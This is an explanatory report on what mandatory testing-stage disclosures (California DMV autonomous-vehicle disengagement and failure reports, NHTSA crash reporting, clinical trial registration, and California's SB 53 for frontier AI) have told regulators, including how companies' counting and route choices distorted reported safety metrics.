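# What mandatory pre-deployment testing disclosures have revealed to regulators

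## What companies must tell regulators while a product is being tested

Testing-stage disclosure is information that a developer must give a regulator about a product it is still testing, before or alongside general release. Governments tend to require it where the tests themselves can hurt people, as when a prototype car drives on a public street or a patient takes an unapproved drug. The developer runs the tests, so it knows far more about how they went than anyone outside the company, and disclosure is meant to narrow that gap.

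Three American reporting systems have run long enough to leave a record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars and collects reports from the permit holders. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required named companies to report certain crashes. A 2007 federal law requires sponsors to list many clinical trials on a public website and later post the results there. Sponsors also send a separate, confidential file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs.

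### The levels of driving automation

Both car regimes use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. As NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels, a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems, or ADS.

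Most of the law depends on whether a system is Level 2 or Level 3. California requires permits and test reports only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can test a Level 2 system on the state's roads without a testing permit. A prototype designed for Level 3 or above stays in that category even with a safety driver behind the wheel. NHTSA treats a prototype as an ADS if the finished system is supposed to be one, and California also goes by what the company designed the vehicle to do.

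### California's three permits

California legalised testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2012. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules, for cars with a test driver, in 2014, and added rules for driverless testing and commercial deployment in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a permit for driverless testing.

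The first permit allows testing with a trained driver in the driver's seat, and the second allows testing with nobody in that seat. Companies may carry members of the public in test cars but may not charge them. Selling the cars or running a paid service requires the third permit, for deployment. Robotaxi companies also need approval from a different state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. Under a revision that took effect on April 28, 2026, companies must complete a minimum test distance at each phase before moving to the next. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum per phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

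An applicant must show that it can pay damages of up to $5 million and must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The California DMV asks for an explanation of how the evidence supports the argument, but not for all of the evidence, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says could be "highly technical and voluminous". A company that wants to go driverless must also report its miles driven and the past year's system failures, crashes and hard braking from testing with a driver. The DMV therefore uses test reports directly in the next permit decision, which is unusual among the regimes described here.

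Until 2026 the reporting duties were simpler, and most of the evidence about California comes from those years. A company with a testing permit had to report any collision within 10 days and file a yearly report on disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving during a test because the technology failed or safe operation required it. The DMV published these reports annually. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they covered only public roads in California and left out simulation, private tracks, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit.

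California's 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with several narrower reports. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists which permit holders must file which reports. Monthly reporting starts on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports are due by September 30.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days or monthly, by severity | Within 5 days or monthly, by severity | Within 5 days or monthly, by severity |
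| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, chiefly Level 3 |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, chiefly Levels 4 and 5 |

A company reports a system failure when a malfunction stops the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving and the human takes over because of it. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. Hard braking means that the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to write up a traffic violation by a self-driving car, and the company must then send the notice to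 the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows the agency to refuse, suspend or revoke a permit if testing poses an unreasonable risk. The agency normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension or revocation, but must act at once on an imminent hazard. It can demand further information about an incident, including sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a collision. Suspension and revocation were the only formal sanctions until the 2026 rules added intermediate measures, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a ban on driving in certain weather.

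The company partly determines how much the public sees. Along with its filings, it must submit a version that redacts confidential business information, meaning material it considers commercially sensitive and wants withheld, and it must justify each redaction. Anyone who asks may then be able to get the redacted version under the state's public records law.

### The federal crash-reporting order

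NHTSA issues no testing permit comparable to California's, but its Standing General Order requires named manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators to report crashes. Before 2021 the agency relied mainly on "early warning" reports from manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), these reports arrived quarterly, did not identify vehicles with automation, and covered a fatal crash only if someone had already alleged a defect.

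The order applies when an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company has five days to report a crash if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. The same deadline applies to an ADS crash if any vehicle had to be towed. Other ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved. Other Level 2 crashes need no report. These terms have been in force since June 2025. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes.

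Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company receives notice of it. Notice is the reporting trigger, meaning the event or knowledge that starts a duty to report. The order defines it very broadly, so a news story, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough, whether or not the company has checked the facts. This favours speed over accuracy. First reports may contain little detail, and companies must update them when they learn something materially new. The trigger also depends on the company finding out about the crash. A robotaxi operator will usually know within minutes from the car's own data, but the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, a limitation the order acknowledges.

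NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The agency uses the reports to decide which crashes to follow up, and it can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. A company that files a late, incomplete or false report can be fined as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, though the total for a related series of violations is capped at about $139 million. The current order runs for three years from April 2025. California requires the same crash reports under state law, even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

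### Two channels for clinical trials

Drug trials have a public channel and a private one, and they carry different things.

Companies disclose trials publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov, a website run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made this compulsory for many trials, and a 2016 rule specified the details. The "responsible party", normally the sponsor that initiates the trial, must comply. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), the requirement covers controlled trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices with a link to the United States, such as a US site. Phase 1 trials, usually the first and smallest in humans, are exempt, as are small feasibility studies of devices.

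Registration means publicly listing a trial's design and planned outcomes, including the primary outcome, the one result chosen in advance to judge the trial. The sponsor must register within 21 days after the first participant enrols, well before anyone should know how the trial turned out. Results are generally due a year after the last participant is examined or treated for the primary outcome, and must cover the primary and secondary outcomes and adverse events. A sponsor still seeking approval for the product, or for a new use of it, can delay this deadline by up to two years. Under the 2016 rule, the NIH must post results within 30 days of receiving them.

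The FDA handles enforcement. It first sends a warning letter called a pre-notice and can then issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) lists the penalties that can follow: up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, another $10,000 for each day the noncompliance continues after the 30 days, and the loss of federal grant money.

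Drug companies had to report trial information privately to regulators before they had to disclose it publicly. Before giving an unapproved drug to people in the United States, a sponsor generally files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the FDA. The file contains the results of animal studies, details of manufacture and the plan for the trial. The sponsor then waits 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial from starting, or halt it later, by imposing a "clinical hold". During the trial the sponsor must report serious and unexpected reactions that it suspects the drug caused, generally within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It also sends a yearly progress report. If the sponsor applies for approval, it submits the trial data, including records on individual patients. These requirements cover phase 1 trials, which are exempt from the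 public disclosure duty. Outsiders see very little of this information, and the FDA will not ordinarily confirm that an IND exists unless the sponsor has already made it public.

### Duties that continue after release

All of these regimes require some reporting after testing ends, so some of what regulators learned from them concerns products already in general use. The federal crash order covers prototypes as well as Level 2 cars that customers bought years ago. In California, companies with a deployment permit must file separate quarterly reports. Clinical trial results are due only after the main data collection ends, and with an extension they may appear after the drug is on sale.

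Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have only recently come under comparable duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. This model report, also called a system card or transparency report, describes how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Much of the testing happens on the company's own computers, where bystanders can't observe it as they can a road test, so a regulator may depend on the developer's account even more than the DMV or NHTSA does.

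### What a disclosure can contain and how it can fail

These duties produce four kinds of information. A rate divides a count of events by a measure of exposure, such as disengagements per thousand miles. The federal crash order alone cannot produce a rate, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. An incident report describes a single event, such as a crash or a patient's reaction to a drug. An advance plan records what the developer intends to do, or how it will judge success, before the results are in. Trial registration is the clearest example, and a safety case serves partly the same purpose because it commits a company to claims that later events can contradict. Full underlying data, such as patient records or raw sensor logs, let a regulator redo the developer's analysis.

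Any of these disclosure duties can fail, and the remedy depends on how. The duty may require the wrong measure, so that even an honest, punctual report reveals little about safety. It may not cover the event that matters, just as California's old rules did not cover crashes in simulation. A company may file a false or incomplete report, or it may file late or never, as happens with some trial results. Or the agency may receive an accurate report on time and not act on it.

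Gaming a reporting duty means meeting the letter of it in a way that makes the report less informative to the regulator, for example by classifying events so that fewer of them count. It is hard to punish because the company has filed the report and hasn't lied in it. Fixing the problem usually requires rewriting the duty.

A claim that a disclosure informed oversight should be backed by something the regulator did because of it, such as opening an inquiry, ordering a recall, changing a permit, refusing an application or writing a new rule. Such actions are documented, while a regulator's general sense of being well informed is not. The standard is demanding because it excludes accidents that never happened because a company knew it would have to report them, and cases where an official read a file, was rightly reassured and did nothing. Causation can also be hard to establish, since an agency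 that opens an inquiry after receiving a crash report may already have seen the crash on the news.

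## Three views on whether these disclosures help regulators

NHTSA, consumer groups and California's legislature hold that even flawed mandatory reports help regulators. Many companies that file them respond that the reports often measure the wrong thing, take a lot of work and can make testing less safe. Several AI policy researchers argue that a report is of little use unless someone outside the company can check it and act on it. These views overlap, and few people who hold one reject the other two outright.

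### Flawed reports still tell a regulator where to look

A federal agency needs approval from the White House's budget office before it can collect information from companies. NHTSA's approval for its crash-reporting order dated from March 2023 and lasted three years, so the agency had to defend the order publicly in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which answers 14 public comments, NHTSA wrote that reports on Level 2 systems had "informed numerous NHTSA investigations" and described the order as "an early-warning mechanism". Staff can ask the company for mileage or anything else they need to examine a crash further, so a report can be useful even if it is incomplete or partly wrong, provided it arrives while the evidence is fresh.

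"Numerous" is not a count, but the agency has also identified reports it did not need. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, it dropped the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes partly because its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, so NHTSA often heard about these crashes outside the order. It stopped asking several companies to report the same crash because the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes confused its staff. These cuts make the agency's defence of the remaining reports more believable, because they show that it judged reports by how useful they were.

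Consumer groups judge the reports against having no disclosure at all. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, praised California's DMV for publishing disengagement and crash reports when Arizona, Washington, Michigan and Pennsylvania required no such disclosure. It argued that without California's rules, the public could not find out what happens when companies use the roads as "private laboratories". AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, made a similar point in draft comments, calling the federal order the "primary structured mechanism" through which NHTSA receives timely incident data.

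Some supporters also criticize the details of the rules. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, backed the extension of NHTSA's order but objected that it lets companies redact crash narratives, which it considers valuable to safety researchers and the public. It also called it a significant weakness that the order relies on companies receiving notice of a crash. Ford, for example, learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks later. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to extend the reporting duty to any manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its vehicles.

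California's legislature gave similar reasons for requiring reports from AI developers. In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But "not all developers" were reporting consistently or in enough detail, so the legislature concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It justified incident reports separately, as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. A voluntary system lets a developer with something to hide publish less, which is when a regulator most needs the information.

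### Some reports measure the wrong thing and change how companies test

In February 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, still supported California's disengagement reports. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to one disengagement per 11,017 miles, and said the reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job. A year later, Claims Journal reported that Waymo had written on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system. Waymo wasn't excusing a bad year, since its figure had improved again, to 13,219 miles. But the metric no longer set Waymo apart, because its rival Cruise had risen from about half of Waymo's figure to 12,221 miles.

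The technical objection is serious, whatever the motive. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and previously the leader of Google's self-driving team, complained in *Defining Progress in 2020* that the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement (Urmson, 2020). He also asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Aurora distinguished two main kinds of disengagement. In a "reactionary" one, the driver takes over because the car seems about to do something unsafe or is driving badly. In a "policy" one, the driver takes over before a situation the software hasn't yet learned to handle, as Aurora's drivers once did before every left turn across oncoming traffic. A company can avoid policy disengagements by not driving in places that would require them.

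Brad Templeton, a writer who worked on Google's car project until 2013 and owns some Google stock, described the same problem in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021). He wrote that each team had its own definition of what to report. Waymo reran its disengagements in simulation and disregarded those where nothing bad would have happened. Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, but a company that counted every precautionary disengagement would look far worse on the same roads.

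The more troubling argument is that the metric can make testing more dangerous. Templeton, posting as brad (2019), argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the public has an interest in the safety of the testing, while the reports measure the quality of the prototype. A poor prototype may be quite safe on the road if its driver takes over early and often, but those takeovers produce a very high disengagement rate. Urmson told Claims Journal that the metric created an "odd incentive", because drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to intervene. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt on another distortion: companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down.

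Urmson and Vogt were describing incentives, and neither remark identifies a crash that resulted from them. Both also had commercial reasons to dislike the comparison. *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020), which calls using these figures as a measuring stick "misguided", gives Aurora's own rate as 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles, or about one every 94 miles. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, though the rules required them to.

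Much of the damage also came from how other people used the figures. A DMV spokesman said the agency never intended the reports for comparing companies, and even Vogt called them inadequate only for "most uses beyond those of the DMV". Publication still created the pressure, because investors and journalists had no other standardised measure. In 2021 even Templeton, after calling the figures almost meaningless, concluded from them that the teams with the lowest scores were not ready for general use.

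Car manufacturers have a different complaint, that NHTSA underestimates the work its order requires. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected that NHTSA counts only the work of filing reports. Manufacturers also have to review every crash they hear about to determine whether they must report it, and keep monitoring the ambiguous ones. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and allows two hours for each. By comparison, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022, though many had nothing to do with automation.

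The burden is likely to grow as Level 2 systems spread. According to the Alliance, a common form of Level 2 assistance was available on roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. The Alliance wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and rely on the early-warning rules and consumer complaints. If the order continues, the Alliance wants companies to report a crash only if the system was engaged within 5 seconds before it, instead of 30. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which was driving.

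The Alliance's strongest point is that NHTSA has not tried to weigh the order's cost against its safety benefit. The Alliance's complaint that the data lack mileage is a weaker argument for reducing reporting. Adding mileage would fix the problem, but the Alliance's recommended changes don't include it, and NHTSA considers it too great a burden for an early-warning system.

### Reports need someone to check them and act on them

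In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and recommended "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state would draw on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, and require them to publish what they find. Outsiders would then be able to check the claims.

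Their best-known argument draws on the history of tobacco companies, which in the 1950s privately funded research that confirmed the dangers of smoking while publicly emphasising doubt. Oil companies later did much the same with climate models. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The tobacco companies had no duty to hand over their research, so their example supports compulsory reporting at least as much as it supports outside verification.

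Bommasani and colleagues also argued that even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, and that developers alone could not fully understand such a new technology. Outside evaluators are far more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues also took seriously the charge of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure in place of real change. They proposed publishing the information widely and having a concrete plan for analysing it and using it to make decisions.

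The legislature borrowed from this report when it wrote SB 53 but left out much of its outside checking. Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments for increasing transparency, but the matching sentence in SB 53's findings omits third-party evaluations. The law requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any.

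ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also objects that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already in use. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, but ARI points out that they can drop a commitment by publishing a new version. SB 53 requires them to justify the change publicly but not to get approval for it.

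Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates AI too early may lock in ineffective rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports offer a way out because they produce evidence for later laws. They say SB 53 already gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, though California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. ARI's description is closer to the text of the law, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but sets up no routine audit of developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues focus mainly on what officials could build on the law.

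When commenters asked for independent checks on crash reports, NHTSA replied that these would add to the reporting burden and delay information it needs quickly. It can investigate the crashes that matter and compare the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints. This is a good answer for events that leave evidence outside the company, as most serious road crashes do, but it is less reassuring for test results that only the developer has seen.

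### What the three sides accept

Hardly anyone in this debate defends ranking companies by raw counts. NHTSA wrote that its order does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and the DMV, Urmson and the Alliance have made the same point about the figures they know.

The critics also want regulators to have information. The Alliance says its members are "not opposed to data collection generally" and would support a national repository that replaced separate state reporting. Urmson preferred regular conversations between the DMV and the companies, while Vogt suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video. Templeton wanted California to stop collecting disengagement reports so that it could look at the safety of testing instead. Even NHTSA, which declined to add outside verification, treats a company's report as one source among several.

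### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements are largely about what happens in practice, so the history of the three regimes can help to settle them.

1. Does the reported number measure safety? Urmson and Templeton think a disengagement rate largely reflects where a company drives and what it chooses to count. If they are right, even a scrupulously honest report could mislead a regulator.

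2. Do reports lead to action? NHTSA says its crash reports inform investigations, while the Alliance doubts that the benefit justifies the work.

3. Do regulators catch reports that are incomplete, late or missing? NHTSA trusts its other sources to expose gaps. Advocates of verification expect companies to get away with more, particularly where the company holds the only record.

4. Do advance plans bind the companies that make them? A developer that names its measure of success before a test should find it harder to choose a flattering one afterwards. ARI's worry is that it will just rewrite the plan, and registered clinical trials offer a long record of what sponsors do.

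5. Do companies obey a duty when nobody enforces it? The case for mandatory reporting assumes that a legal requirement produces information that volunteers would not. That assumption is in trouble if companies ignore the requirement and pay nothing for it.

6. Does more data help? Vogt and Consumer Watchdog, who agree on little else, both asked for video. NHTSA has turned down near misses and mileage as too burdensome for routine reports. The FDA receives far more detailed data than either car regulator, which makes it the best place to see what a regulator can do with them.

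7. Does any of this transfer to AI? Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on other industries while warning that history "never repeats precisely". AI tests, unlike road tests, may have no outside witnesses.

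## Whether a reported number measures safety

California's DMV required companies to report disengagements for more than a decade before it dropped the requirement in 2026. Journalists used the figures to rank companies, and companies advertised them in good years. The last reports covered the year to November 30, 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads, according to the DMV. Three days after that period ended, the agency proposed to stop collecting disengagement figures.

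### What companies had to count

A company had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, an article about the 2017 reports, calls this definition vague. The usual rate is disengagements per 1,000 miles driven in autonomous mode, though companies often preferred the inverse, miles per disengagement.

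Whether the technology failed is mostly a matter of fact, but someone at the company had to judge whether safety required a takeover. That judgment depended on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, which nobody can observe, and the company had an interest in the answer.

In November 2017 a Twitter user described seeing a self-driving car called Pickle run a red light in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. Cruise told Jalopnik that the light had changed while the car was on the crosswalk, and that the test driver took over to avoid blocking it. Cruise's annual report lists four disengagements for that month but does not include this takeover. The company said it was left out because no system had failed and immediate safety had not required the driver to take over.

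That reading is defensible, since a car on a crosswalk may be a nuisance without being an emergency. But a regulator would probably want to know that a prototype had ended up on one, and the DMV could not have learned this from the report.

A year earlier, Cruise had reported only "qualifying disengagements", a term it declined to explain. It reported six for November 2016, over nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco, or about one every 380 miles. Someone involved in the testing told The Information, a technology news site, that a car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, in several dozen miles of driving. That would be roughly one every 10 miles, nearly 40 times the reported rate. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but even if it is several times too high, Cruise left out most of the disengagements this person considered safety-related.

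Companies also disagreed about routine cases. Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them.

Such choices can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose three companies each test a car for 1,000 miles, and each driver takes over 20 times. In each case, twelve takeovers are routine, six are precautions that a later simulation shows were unnecessary, and two prevent a crash. The first company reports all 20, the second leaves out the routine ones and reports eight, and the third reports only the two that prevented a crash. The first company's rate is ten times the third's, although the cars drove identically.

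### Routes and drivers

The choice of route can change the rate about as much. A system might need help once every 2,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a freeway. A company that does 90% of its driving in the city would report 0.455 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Another company with the same system that does 90% on the freeway would report 0.095 and look almost five times better.

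The real gap between Cruise and Waymo in the 2017 reports was about that size. Cruise had 105 disengagements in 131,671 miles, or about 0.8 per 1,000 miles, while Waymo had 0.18 per 1,000 over 352,545 miles. Waymo may well have had the better system. But as Claims Journal noted two years later, Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs and on freeways. The rates alone can't show whether the gap came from the systems or from where they were tested.

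Instructions to test drivers also affect the rate, since early and frequent takeovers push it up, as Templeton pointed out. A falling rate may therefore mean that the car has improved, or that drivers are putting other people on the road at greater risk by waiting longer to take over.

An outsider could infer little from Apple's figures. According to Claims Journal, Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to about 118 in 2019, while cutting its test mileage significantly. Its software may have improved that much in a year, but Apple may also have changed where it drove, what it told its drivers or what it counted, and any of these would have produced the same kind of jump.

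### How much of the ranking was chance

The leading companies had so few disengagements that their ranking would have meant little even if every company had counted the same events on the same streets. In the 2019 reports, Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles over 1.45 million miles, or about 110 in total, and Cruise had 0.082 per 1,000 miles over 831,040 miles, or about 68.

Waymo's rate was therefore about 0.92 times Cruise's. If we treat disengagements as independent events that happen at a constant underlying rate, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/110 + 1/68), or about 0.154, which gives a 95% interval for the true ratio of roughly 0.68 to 1.25. Waymo's underlying rate could have been about a third lower than Cruise's or a quarter higher, so the reports did not establish which company needed takeovers less often, let alone which was safer.

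The real uncertainty is larger than this. Disengagements aren't independent, because a single software fault or awkward junction can cause several of them.

Each company would have needed about 1,250 disengagements for a gap of 8% to fall just outside the range expected from chance. At their 2019 rates, that would have taken about 16 million miles of driving each, compared with the nearly 2.9 million miles driven that year by all 62 companies required to report.

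The problem is worse for small companies. If one reported three disengagements in 30,000 miles, its rate of 0.1 per 1,000 miles would put it just behind Waymo and Cruise. But the 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 48,000 miles, several times better than Waymo's, to one in 3,400, several times worse.

In the most extreme case, Tesla reported a single autonomous drive in California in 2019, 12 miles around the perimeter of its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. A car that needed help every four miles on average would have about a 5% chance of completing that drive without help.

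Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo in 2017, or the 134% rise in Cruise's miles per disengagement in 2019. A company's trend over time is probably the most informative thing in the reports, because the same people choose the routes and apply the counting rules each year. But the trend is informative only if they do both consistently, and the published rate doesn't show whether they did.

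### Staying outside the count

The rate covered only driving that companies had to report, and they could do much of their development outside that requirement. Tesla held a California testing permit but reported no autonomous test miles for 2017. It told the DMV that it did "shadow-testing", collecting data from the partly automated cars its customers were already driving. Those cars were below Level 3, so customers' drives produced no disengagement reports.

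Other companies reduced their exposure in less striking ways. In 2019 Aurora drove 39,729 test miles on public roads, only 13,429 of them fully autonomous, and ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Aurora had good reasons to prefer simulation, which is safer than testing in traffic. Claims Journal also reported that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure requirements.

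Companies also no longer had to report disengagements once they moved their cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, so the requirement ended as the number of passengers grew. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required the reports in both phases. Even then, disengagements would have been a poor measure for driverless cars, because they have no test driver to take over. As the DMV later pointed out, an automated system can remain engaged while the car is stuck in the road.

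The 2026 rules address one of these exits, the company's own choice of automation level. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the California DMV to rely on the manufacturer's certification, and the agency refused. The DMV accepts the engineering standard's principle that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", so it starts from what the manufacturer says it designed. But it may compare that claim with owner's manuals, marketing, incident data, press reports and whistleblower disclosures, and challenge it if the evidence contradicts it.

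This should cover a company that calls its system "driver assistance" in a permit dispute but "self-driving" in its advertisements. The rules would be much harder to apply to a manufacturer that consistently tells customers to supervise the car, even if it uses their driving to develop a driverless product.

### The DMV changes its mind

In April 2025 the California DMV intended to keep disengagement reports and make them stricter. Under the plan in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), companies would have filed monthly instead of yearly, used standard categories, and reported every takeover that the test driver thought appropriate, "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predicted whether a crash would have followed. The only exceptions were expected disengagements, such as those in a planned test or at the edge of the area where the system was designed to work.

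According to the same document, the DMV used the reports to "facilitate conversations with manufacturers" about how their systems were developing and how they were fixing problems. It also planned to use them when companies applied to test without a driver. The conversations may have been valuable, but outsiders can't see what came of them. A refused permit or a new restriction would be better evidence that the DMV had used the number in a decision.

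The April plan would have removed most of the company's discretion by counting nearly every takeover. But the reports would have filled up with takeovers that had little to do with danger, and the most cautious test drivers would have produced the worst figures. The Alliance objected on both grounds. It wanted the DMV to eliminate the reports and ask instead for events with clear safety relevance, such as system failures.

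By December 2025 the California DMV had agreed. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the change to comments from stakeholders, who argued that reporting system failures would show real risks without "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". In the final statement, published with the 2026 rules, the DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

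The DMV's verdict is striking because less than a year earlier it had wanted the same reports monthly. Its explanation closely follows the industry's. Companies had told the DMV that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture similar situations, and that disengagements are the least connected to safety because drivers often take over for routine reasons. The DMV wrote that it accepted these comments.

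The final statement's account of the old rule is also questionable. It says companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the legal definition covered only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the reports were full of routine events, some companies were reporting more than the rule required. Cruise's omissions suggest the opposite problem, underreporting, which a narrower definition would not fix.

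The case against disengagement reports doesn't depend on the industry's opinion, however. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), disagreed with the companies on many other points in the new rules, but wrote that it did "not necessarily oppose" replacing these reports. It objected to the DMV's proposed replacement.

### System failures

For tests with a driver, the closest substitute is the system failure report, which covers only takeovers prompted by a malfunction. It gives the time, the coordinates, a cause from a fixed list and a description in non-technical language. The fixed list of causes should make these reports easier to compare than the old reports were.

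The company still decides whether to report an event, and it must now judge both whether the system malfunctioned and whether that was why the driver took over. SFMTA called the new term "perhaps even more problematic" than disengagement, because it seemed "entirely subjective". It asked the DMV to publish the reporting templates so that others could judge whether the templates reduced the subjectivity.

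The new definition also bases reporting on whether something malfunctioned instead of whether the situation was dangerous. Suppose every sensor and computer works as designed, but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver grabs the wheel. The company had to report this under the old definition because safety required the takeover. It can now argue that it doesn't have to, because nothing malfunctioned.

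A company could reasonably argue that the reporting duty covers faults but not bad judgement by a system that is working as designed. Safety engineers usually distinguish between these two sources of hazard, and the DMV does the same in its own rules, which require a safety case to cover both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". The DMV could answer that bad judgement is a form of degraded performance, since the December 2025 draft, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), includes cases in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

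The Pickle takeover would probably go unreported again under the 2026 rules. Cruise said that no system had failed, which would be enough to keep the takeover out of the monthly report.

### Immobilizations

The requirement to report immobilizations came from a problem that the disengagement reports had missed. As driverless cars became more common in 2021 and 2022, the DMV began to hear about vehicles stopped on public roads. Companies did not have to report these incidents to the DMV. Federal regulators opened an investigation into such incidents at Cruise in December 2022.

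A company must now report how long a driverless car was stuck, how someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. This is the hardest of the new measures to hide because other people can see a car stuck in traffic.

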